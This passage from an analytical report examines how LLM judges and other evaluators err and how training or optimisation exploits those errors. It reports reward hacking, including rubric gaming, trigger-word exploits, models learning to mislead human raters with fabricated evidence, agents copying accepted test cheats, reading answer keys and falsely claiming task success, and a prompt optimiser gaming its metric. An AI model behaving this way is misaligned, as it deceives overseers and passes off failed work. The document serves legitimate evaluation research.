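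| F1 score | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 0% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 60.5% |
| Youden's index | 0 | 0.21 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of approved work that is good. It ignores correct rejections, so it ranks the useless evaluator first, as accuracy does. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Youden's index is their sum minus 1, which is also the slope of the line in the pass-rate formula and the denominator of the correction. Neither balanced accuracy nor Youden's index depends on how much of the labelled work is good.

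*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) bases its main argument on that independence. In its example, two judges looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. The other caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has the higher Youden's index (0.61 against 0.49). In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the best at ranking five models. The figure was 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

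Two judges can have nearly the same accuracy and opposite faults. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, which almost matches the example judge's accuracy. But its errors were nearly all false alarms, often on answers that were right but not specific enough. The published counts work out to a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%.

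Youden's index weights both rates equally, which suits comparing models but may not suit a hospital that would accept many false alarms to avoid one false pass, or a small team that cannot review many alarms. Reporting both rates gives more information than any single summary and takes little extra space.

### Fourteen judges that seldom disapprove

Jain and colleagues studied a task with many acceptable answers. They had 14 models write feedback to help high-school students fix 366 faulty Python programs the students had written. All 14 models then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The labels for one model already existed, and labelling the feedback from the other five took an estimated 200 person-hours.

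Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because invalid feedback was rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, and approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. With this data's mix of valid and invalid feedback, its accuracy comes to about 82%, compared with about 91% for a judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback. Choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore have ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its balanced accuracy was higher (69% against 60.5%).

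A majority vote of several judges achieved a specificity of only 19.2%. Voting strengthens whichever verdict is more common, so it helps only when each judge is right more often than wrong, and these judges were usually wrong about bad feedback. If each had a specificity of 25% and they made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 14 would have caught about 4% of the bad feedback.

However, their mistakes were far from independent. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges. If each judge had missed items at the same rate but independently, that share would have been under 2%. This limits every voting scheme, because counting the votes differently can't catch an item that no judge voted against.

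Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges call it invalid. Specificity rose to 30.9%, with a sensitivity of 95.5%. The veto also improved the estimates of how much of each model's feedback was valid. After repairs to missing and badly formatted verdicts, the largest error across the six labelled models was 4.8 points with majority voting and 2.8 points with the veto. The worst single judge was wrong by 17.6 points. The four-vote threshold was chosen using the same human labels, so part of the veto's advantage may come from fitting the rule to the data.

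Their third method is a regression built on the pass-rate formula. Each of the 196 pairings of a writer and a judge gives one observed pass rate. The regression finds the 14 quality rates and 28 error rates that best fit these pass rates while staying close to the human labels. Without any labels, it was wrong by up to 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can come from either a lenient judge or a good writer. With labels for one model, it did as well as the veto, and with labels for five, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

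Jain and colleagues call this a twofold improvement, but the comparison slightly overstates the regression's advantage. The veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors, while the regression's 1.2 is an average over six tests with one unseen model each. The task was also easy in one respect, because five of the six models had true quality rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's rate as the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is useful but modest given that it uses 14 judges and five labelled datasets.

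The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from 2025. *SLMJury* (2026) also found leniency, with approvals of wrong answers making up 60 to 65% of the mistakes for its three best small models. But the strict legal judge shows that not all judges are lenient, so a developer needs labels from the task at hand to learn whether their judge is lenient or strict.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

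Labels are relevant only to the question the labellers answered. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change an order or a flight, and a program then checks mainly whether the database ended up in the right state. In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck shirt. The agent reported that both modifications were complete, but one pending order had never changed. Three human raters still gave the conversation an average of 5.5 out of 7, and an LLM judge gave it 7.

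The human panel rated 40 of 150 conversations as satisfying (5 or more out of 7). The agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%), almost the same as the failure rate across all 150 (57.3%). A satisfying rating was therefore no help in telling whether the agent had done the job.

In terms of error rates, the panel "approved" 27% of the successful conversations and 27% of the failed ones. Its specificity was 73%, far better than that of Jain and colleagues' judges, but its Youden's index was zero. Specificity alone can mislead too, because an evaluator that rejects most work, good or bad, will have high specificity.

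The instructions told the raters to judge the feeling of being served, not the mechanics, and the raters could not see what the agent did in the database, so this result does not show that people are bad at recognising failure. The raters measured satisfaction consistently. Using their ratings as labels for task success would be a mistake, one that developers make when they validate an LLM judge against user satisfaction and then use it to choose which agent to release.

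Bodhwani and colleagues also built agents known to be bad. They ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations with the same instructions and tools. Three had ordinary settings, five had milder handicaps such as more random sampling, and four had severe limits on the length of each output, the number of steps or the errors allowed. Average task success was 66% with ordinary settings and 5% with severe limits.

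| Configuration | Task success | LLM judge that sees the agent's actions (out of 7) | Human satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 4.08 | 4.15 |
| Very short outputs | 20% | 2.27 | 2.94 |
| At most six steps | 0% | 2.70 | 4.64 |
| Several limits combined | 0% | 1.65 | 2.69 |

The agent that had to stop after six steps never completed a task, but people rated it above all three ordinary agents. Its messages were helpful until the conversation broke off. The panel rated only 150 conversations, so each of these averages rests on few ratings and the exact order may not hold. The judge with access to the agents' actions gave all four crippled agents lower scores than any of the others.

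That is a fair test of one kind of failure. Most of the crippled agents failed because something cut them off, and a free check of whether the conversation had finished ranked the 12 configurations slightly better than the judge did (its rank correlation with task success was 0.87, against the judge's 0.80). However, only 3.5% of 1,485 failures by ordinary agents happened because the agent was cut off, while in the rest the conversation ended normally but the work was wrong.

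### What the judge can see

The larger part of *GAUGE* covers 25 agents, built on 14 models from six providers, and about 3,700 conversations. In it, Bodhwani and colleagues gave the same LLM judges two roles. In one, the judge acted as an ordinary shopper and read only the visible conversation. In the other, it acted as an operations supervisor and could also see the customer's goal and every action the agent took.

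With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 40.2% of all conversations had failed. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations the "shopper" found satisfying and 20.0% among those the "supervisor" approved. To compare the two without choosing a pass mark, Bodhwani and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. The shopper's AUC was 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.5), and the supervisor's was 0.73. Based on the published counts, the supervisor rejected about 80% of failed conversations (its specificity) and approved about 53% of successful ones (its sensitivity).

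A more capable judge made less difference. All four judges ranked the agents in much the same order. Bodhwani and colleagues also tested three of the judges as agents, and GPT-5.4 was the weakest of the three, yet its ranking of the agents tied for best. They conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence, not on its capability.

The first half of this conclusion is plausible, because a judge cannot know about a database entry it never sees, however intelligent it is. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two leading models scored an agent's answer at 0.85 or higher out of 1, although a log of the agent's actions showed that it had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. But in *GAUGE*, the supervisor and the shopper differed in both their evidence and their instructions. The supervisor had more evidence and was asked to judge whether the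 agent had resolved the task, while the shopper was asked to report a feeling.

There is also evidence that access to the full record isn't enough for a judge to detect failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges on τ²-bench conversations in which the agent had either succeeded or falsely announced success. The judges could read the whole record, and in one version they also received the official task specification. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded an AUC of 0.65. Judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs, trained on labelled examples, reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the records contained clues that the judges failed to use.

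Differences in method explain some of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Advani set a harder test by leaving out the failures that an agent admits to, which are presumably the easiest to spot, and most of the judges were older. Together, the studies suggest that a judge needs to see the agent's actions to evaluate this kind of work, but that even then it may trust the agent's account of them, a weakness that a program checking the database does not have.

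### Right about the order, unsure about neighbours

Despite its errors on single conversations, the supervisor judge ranked the 25 agents almost as the database checks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This can happen because, under the pass-rate formula, a better agent gets a higher expected pass rate as long as Youden's index is above zero and the error rates are about the same for every agent. Averaging over many conversations also removes much of the noise.

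The ranking was much less reliable among agents of similar quality. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge preferred the worse one in under 1% of pairs. When the gap was smaller, it preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs (27 of 87, 95% confidence interval 12% to 50%). A coin toss would be wrong half the time. Developers usually choose between close candidates, such as two versions of the same agent, so the 31% error rate matters more to them than the correlation.

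Some of these errors may come from the reference rather than the judge. Each agent's measured success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points. If two agents' true success rates differ by 5 points and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the measured rates will put the agents in the wrong order about one time in eight, assuming independent errors. Bodhwani and colleagues argue against this explanation because the five scoring methods they compared rarely made the same mistakes. Of the 60 close pairs that at least one method got wrong, only 4 were wrong under all five. Noise in the reference is therefore unlikely to explain all the errors, though it could still explain some.

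Averaging the four judges left the error rate at 31%. The rate fell to about 15% when the judge could decline to rank a pair whose score gap was within its own sampling noise, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

### When false alarms are the problem

Evaluators can also err in the other direction, by reporting too many failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each looks for one kind of failure in AI responses, such as a factual error, flattery or an abrupt ending. Over six months and 2.5 million evaluations, the company's evaluators reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined them and did not confirm 94%. One evaluator's pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, only because a vendor had upgraded the model it ran on.

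The team then ran its 21 evaluators on 2,482 artificial test cases and checked the flags. Of 4,002 flags, 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. To reduce the false alarms, the team chose a suitable model for each evaluator, rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear and serious violations counted as failures, and ran most evaluators several times, raising a flag only if every run reported a failure. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were real failures.

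Such a drop could mean that the evaluators had stopped detecting failures. After the changes, eight of them flagged none of the 2,482 cases, as an evaluator that approves everything would. A second set of 570 severe failures, written to test for this, included 12 to 79 for each evaluator. All 21 evaluators caught every failure in their sets. By a slightly stricter version of the bound given earlier, the evaluator with the smallest set would catch at least 73.5% of such failures, and the one with the largest would catch at least 95.4%.

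These failures were deliberately unmistakable, so the result provides little evidence about moderate or borderline ones. The team also tuned the evaluators on the test cases it used to report the improvement, and checked the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before. The precision of 49% may not hold on real traffic. Precision almost certainly improved, though, since false flags fell from 3,978 to 45.

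Jain and colleagues' minority veto let 4 of 14 judges reject an item. MagicSchool did the reverse and approved an item if a single run was favourable. Both rules can be sensible, because the practical effect of an error rate depends on how much of the work is bad (the base rate). The table shows one judge, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, at different base rates.

| Share of work that is bad | Approved work that is bad | Rejected work that is good |
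|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | 4% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 98% |

The reliability of a judge's verdicts depends on how much of the work is bad, even if the judge stays the same. When most of it is bad, as in the human panel's sample in *GAUGE*, a rejection is nearly always right and false passes are the main danger. If only one item in a thousand is bad, approvals are almost always right, but nearly every alarm is false. MagicSchool's original evaluators wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the cases they checked. That rate would be respectable on many tasks, but genuine failures were so scarce that the false alarms overwhelmed the analysts. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for each real failure may stop paying attention.

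Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that false alarms are the main problem for any mature set of evaluators. That seems right when people must read a queue of alarms, but it doesn't follow when the verdicts are used to calculate a pass rate. Jain and colleagues' data also contained little bad work, yet false passes were still the problem because they made each model look better than it was. Base rates don't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since their judges also had different instructions and habits, and only labels could show which way each judge erred.

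### What labels cannot settle

Good labels take a lot of work to produce. In Jain and colleagues' study, labeling the output of five models on one task took 200 person-hours. A new task would need new labels, and a new version of the judge might too, as the overnight change at MagicSchool suggests.

Even careful people make errors when labeling. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently check 80 conversations for defects. The annotators agreed on 72, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. A single analyst counted the 23 defects in the silent gate's batch, so the true number may well be higher.

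A few label errors can badly distort specificity when bad work is rare. Suppose a flawless evaluator judges 1,000 submissions, of which 900 are good. If the labellers find all 100 bad ones but wrongly mark 2% of the good ones as bad, they will label 118 submissions as bad. The evaluator correctly approves the 18 good ones, so its measured specificity drops from 100% to 85%. An analyst can limit the damage by having someone re-examine each submission that the evaluator approved but the labellers marked as bad.

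That check does not catch errors that the evaluator and the labellers share, and the more errors they share, the better the evaluator looks. Suppose an evaluator rejects 25 of 100 bad items, and the labellers notice those 25 and another 25. The 50 bad items that both missed count as good work that the evaluator correctly approved, so its measured specificity is 50% when the real value is 25%.

In a full-scale example from *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 played the shopper, and neither its ratings nor the human panel's distinguished completed tasks from failed ones. Its ratings still had a correlation of 0.85 with the panel's, about as high as the raters' agreement with one another, so it would be an excellent judge by the usual standard of validation.

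Using other models as labellers makes shared errors more likely. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a jury of three language models gave the same answer as another judge on 73 of the 84 items where that judge most confidently disagreed with the label. When four models reject the same label, they may all be making the same error, or the label may be wrong. More votes from similar models cannot show which explanation is right, so someone has to examine the work.

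## Experiments that optimise against an imperfect evaluator

Sensitivity and specificity describe an evaluator's errors on a fixed batch of work. In training or an automatic search, the batch changes because the system keeps whatever scores well and produces more of it. The evaluator's errors therefore affect which work it judges next.

Suppose a judge marks answers out of 10 and gives every long answer one point too many. If half of a model's answers are long, its average score is half a point too high, and anyone who knows about the bias can subtract it. Now suppose an optimiser keeps any change that raises the score, and that padding a short answer lowers its true quality by 0.3 points. Padding all the short answers would raise the average score by 0.35 points and lower the average quality by 0.15, so the optimiser would keep the change. The bias now leads the optimiser to make answers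 worse until no short ones are left.

A bias that affects every answer equally does no such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. The dangerous errors are those a system can trigger by changing its work without improving it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In a typical study, a model writes several answers to each question, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Random errors only weaken the signal, since a model cannot learn to cause them. The expected advantage of a good answer over a bad one shrinks to Youden's index,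 the slope of the pass-rate formula. Theory predicts slower learning if the index is positive, no learning if it is zero and learning in the wrong direction if it is negative. One model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives an index of 0.2. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

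Errors that a model can trigger are far more harmful. In one experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the model did not learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi note that an exploitable error can ruin training even if it is rare at the start, so a low error rate on labelled work is weak evidence that a checker is safe to train against. Their evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

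### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Tracking quality during optimisation requires trusted scores for a huge number of answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score and recorded the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

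The experiments used two methods to optimise against the proxy score. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score is

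*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, α measures how much the optimisation improves real quality, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. In the second, it disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Between the peak and the point where the gain disappears, the model is getting worse but is still better than the original, so a developer who compares it only with the original will see an improvement and may not notice the decline.

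For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. That is a stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data, although the larger search only increases *d* from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence during training worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model diverged but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

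The design's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. It used the same GPT-3 architecture as the models that learned from it, and the experiment could not reveal errors they all shared.

### What later experiments confirm and revise

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Assuming that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved two ceilings on the average gain in quality. With a KL divergence of *K*, it cannot exceed

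σ√(2*K*),

and with *M* comparisons, it cannot exceed

σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. The first ceiling fits the early part of the 2022 curves, where doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The second exists because *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* random answers is only so good. It rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only 40%. Once the divergence exceeds roughly log(*pM*), further optimisation has little data behind it and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

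In the experiments, the peak gold score closely followed √(log *M*), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, log *M* fit almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues still treated a model's scores as the truth, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

The true reward often rises and then falls, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues showed in 2025 that the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

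Updating the proxy seems to help only for a while. The survey reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), when the proxy output only a number, training over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round, even after updates. A proxy that had also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more robust.

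Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and an LLM judge rewarded the model for each item it found in the answer. A panel of three leading models checked the same items but had no influence on training. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the medical training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the items for which the model had newly gained credit at each check, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

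With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 21% of newly credited items, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end. But the stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubric. The panel preferred the final model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

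Researchers can also plant biases in a judge to study how training comes to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models exploited six of eight planted biases, after anywhere from 68 to 478 training steps. A short run without reward hacking therefore does not show that a judge is safe for a long one.

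Labels collected before training may also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That measurement came from outside reinforcement learning, and few studies have tracked the same change during training.

### Training on human approval

These experiments treated one model's judgments as the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used people as the evaluators and compared their verdicts with known answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model.

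The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students had ten minutes to test it. A pilot study had found that the students usually wrote two or three simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

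| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False passes before training | False passes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The false-pass rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain their increase. On the reading task, the evaluators' specificity fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward, which is worse than chance. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests the students wrote, although training had never used those tests.

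Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the reading experiment, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They noticed that the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The code had cut each story to a small fraction of its length before showing it to the model. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never shown the story at all. Neither model could identify the right answer, so training could reward only persuasion.

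Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

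Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. Their paper did not mention the cuts. The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so it does not overturn the measured rise in false passes for the models that people judged. That rise shows that training can make errors harder for people to spot even when nobody intends it to. It is poor evidence of how often this happens when the model and the reward model have the information they need.

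### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

Wahi (2026) draws the contrast between a wrong number and a wrong direction in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a report on several months of automatic prompt optimisation. In each optimisation loop, an optimiser, itself an LLM, rewrites another system's prompt (its written instructions) without retraining any model. The loop then runs that system on a set of cases, scores the results, often with an LLM judge, and keeps the new prompt if the score has not fallen. Wahi used ten sets of cases, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality.

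The first incident occurred in an early prototype of a loop for improving a code judge. The judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and the loop was meant to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. In one rewrite, the optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge replied in ordinary prose, without the expected rating fields. The program that read its replies hit an error each time and silently filled in a 3 for every rating. The mean error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the placeholder as the winner.

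For example, suppose reviewers rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge's mean error is 1 point. Answering 3 every time would give a mean error of only half a point, although such ratings contain no information about the code. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but a table in the same paper counts the incident among rejections by automatic checks, so it is unclear whether those checks caught it or would only have caught it later.

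In the second incident, an agent reviewed documents and explained its findings. A judge compared each explanation with a reference and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The reasoning score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The two percentages probably cover different numbers of cases. The document sets scored this way had fewer than 20 cases each, and at that size 23.1% must be 3 of 13, while 80.0% requires 5, 10 or 15 cases. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the unchanged precision still suggests that the higher score reflected no real improvement.

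In the third incident, the judge worked as intended but the label was wrong. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text and, if it was missing, marked the document as compliant. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but received the compliant label. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the correct report as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, leaving it with no instructions for catching that kind of violation. In an ordinary evaluation, the bad label would have affected the agent's score on only one case.

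These incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often. Wahi collected them in the course of other work, using test sets of 9 to 100 cases. All the models came from one family, each reported pass rate came from a single run, and outsiders can't reproduce the work because the systems are internal. Some runs were contaminated because agents had found the answer key in stored files.

### Six attempts to repair the judge

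Wahi also tried to fix the code judge by rewriting its instructions. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference scores for 54 repositories (collections of code). The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
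| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in back-end code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in front-end code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

The last change made the judge write its reasons before its score and left the rubric as it was. Wahi argues that a judge that scores first will then invent reasons to justify the score, and concludes more generally that constraining what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently.

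The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a gain of five repositories, or only three compared with the original rubric. Even if the new order gained five matches and lost none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 16. The lower mean error also suggests an improvement. But senior engineers had scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39. The judge may therefore have moved closer to that model's scores rather than the engineers'.

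In a related test, a prompt tuned on 15 repositories matched 80% of their reference scores but only 51.9% across all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. The 15 are probably the ones the engineers scored, in which case the change from human to model labels could also explain part of the gap.

### Cheats that spread without training

An evaluator's mistakes can influence later work even if nobody trains a model or rewrites its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited special-casing test inputs and required agents to report a task they could not complete. An automatic system accepted any code that passed the visible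 tests, so it rejected every correct solution and accepted successful cheats. This gives a Youden's index of −1 if those are the only two kinds of submission.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and the verdicts on it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Experiments with planted records support the idea that seeing an accepted cheat causes agents to cheat. Adding one to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. The 44% rate was high partly because the instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated before seeing any example, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

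Rejecting a cheat afterwards did surprisingly little to stop agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. When the record contained no verdict, a warning from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

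Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, and the agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But agents can also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct solution can pass, even when the cheat was rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right. Hiding rejected cheats from other agents would help separate the two effects, but Vaid did not test this.

The effect did not appear in every model, and it did not always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, slightly more than the 32% of those whose predecessors had seen an empty record. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Agents with solvable tasks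 would have less reason to cheat.

### Warning signs and what they miss

The clearest warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while a held-out score stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps, using questions unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the researchers watch whether the two score curves separate. A judge that is always half a point too generous raises its whole curve by the same amount, so this error cannot create or hide a divergence.

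A downturn in the held-out score is more worrying than a wide gap between the curves, because a gap does not by itself mean that quality is falling. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap than best-of-*n* sampling but went on to reach a higher gold score. Gupta and Joshi also describe a case in which weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but held-out accuracy barely moved and the model was no worse.

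The absence of a gap can be just as misleading. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong judge and the panel used the same rubric, so both scores rose while the answers got worse in ways the rubric did not cover. Held-out documents would not have exposed Wahi's inverted label if the same faulty program had labelled them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with one judge learned to fool the gold judge too. It is hard to choose a held-out check that avoids the training evaluator's flaw when nobody knows the flaw in advance.

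Small held-out sets are also a problem. On Wahi's largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain was 2 cases out of 19, and rerunning a test could change the result by one case. Developers who repeatedly use a held-out score to choose between versions also start to optimise for it, so it gradually stops being an independent check.

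Another sign is that the gains are concentrated in surface features. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics went to items that an answer could satisfy by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training, the medical answers satisfied 42.5% of these items, up from 27.6%. For items about accuracy or things to avoid, the share slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. Judges without the rubric found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. Developers can test for this by rewording the answers without changing their meaning and scoring them again. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after rewording.

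This test misses deceptions that survive rewording. An invented statistic remains in a paraphrase, and Wen and colleagues' faulty programs passed the students' tests because of what the code did, not how it looked. The test can also raise false suspicions, because clearer wording is sometimes a real improvement.

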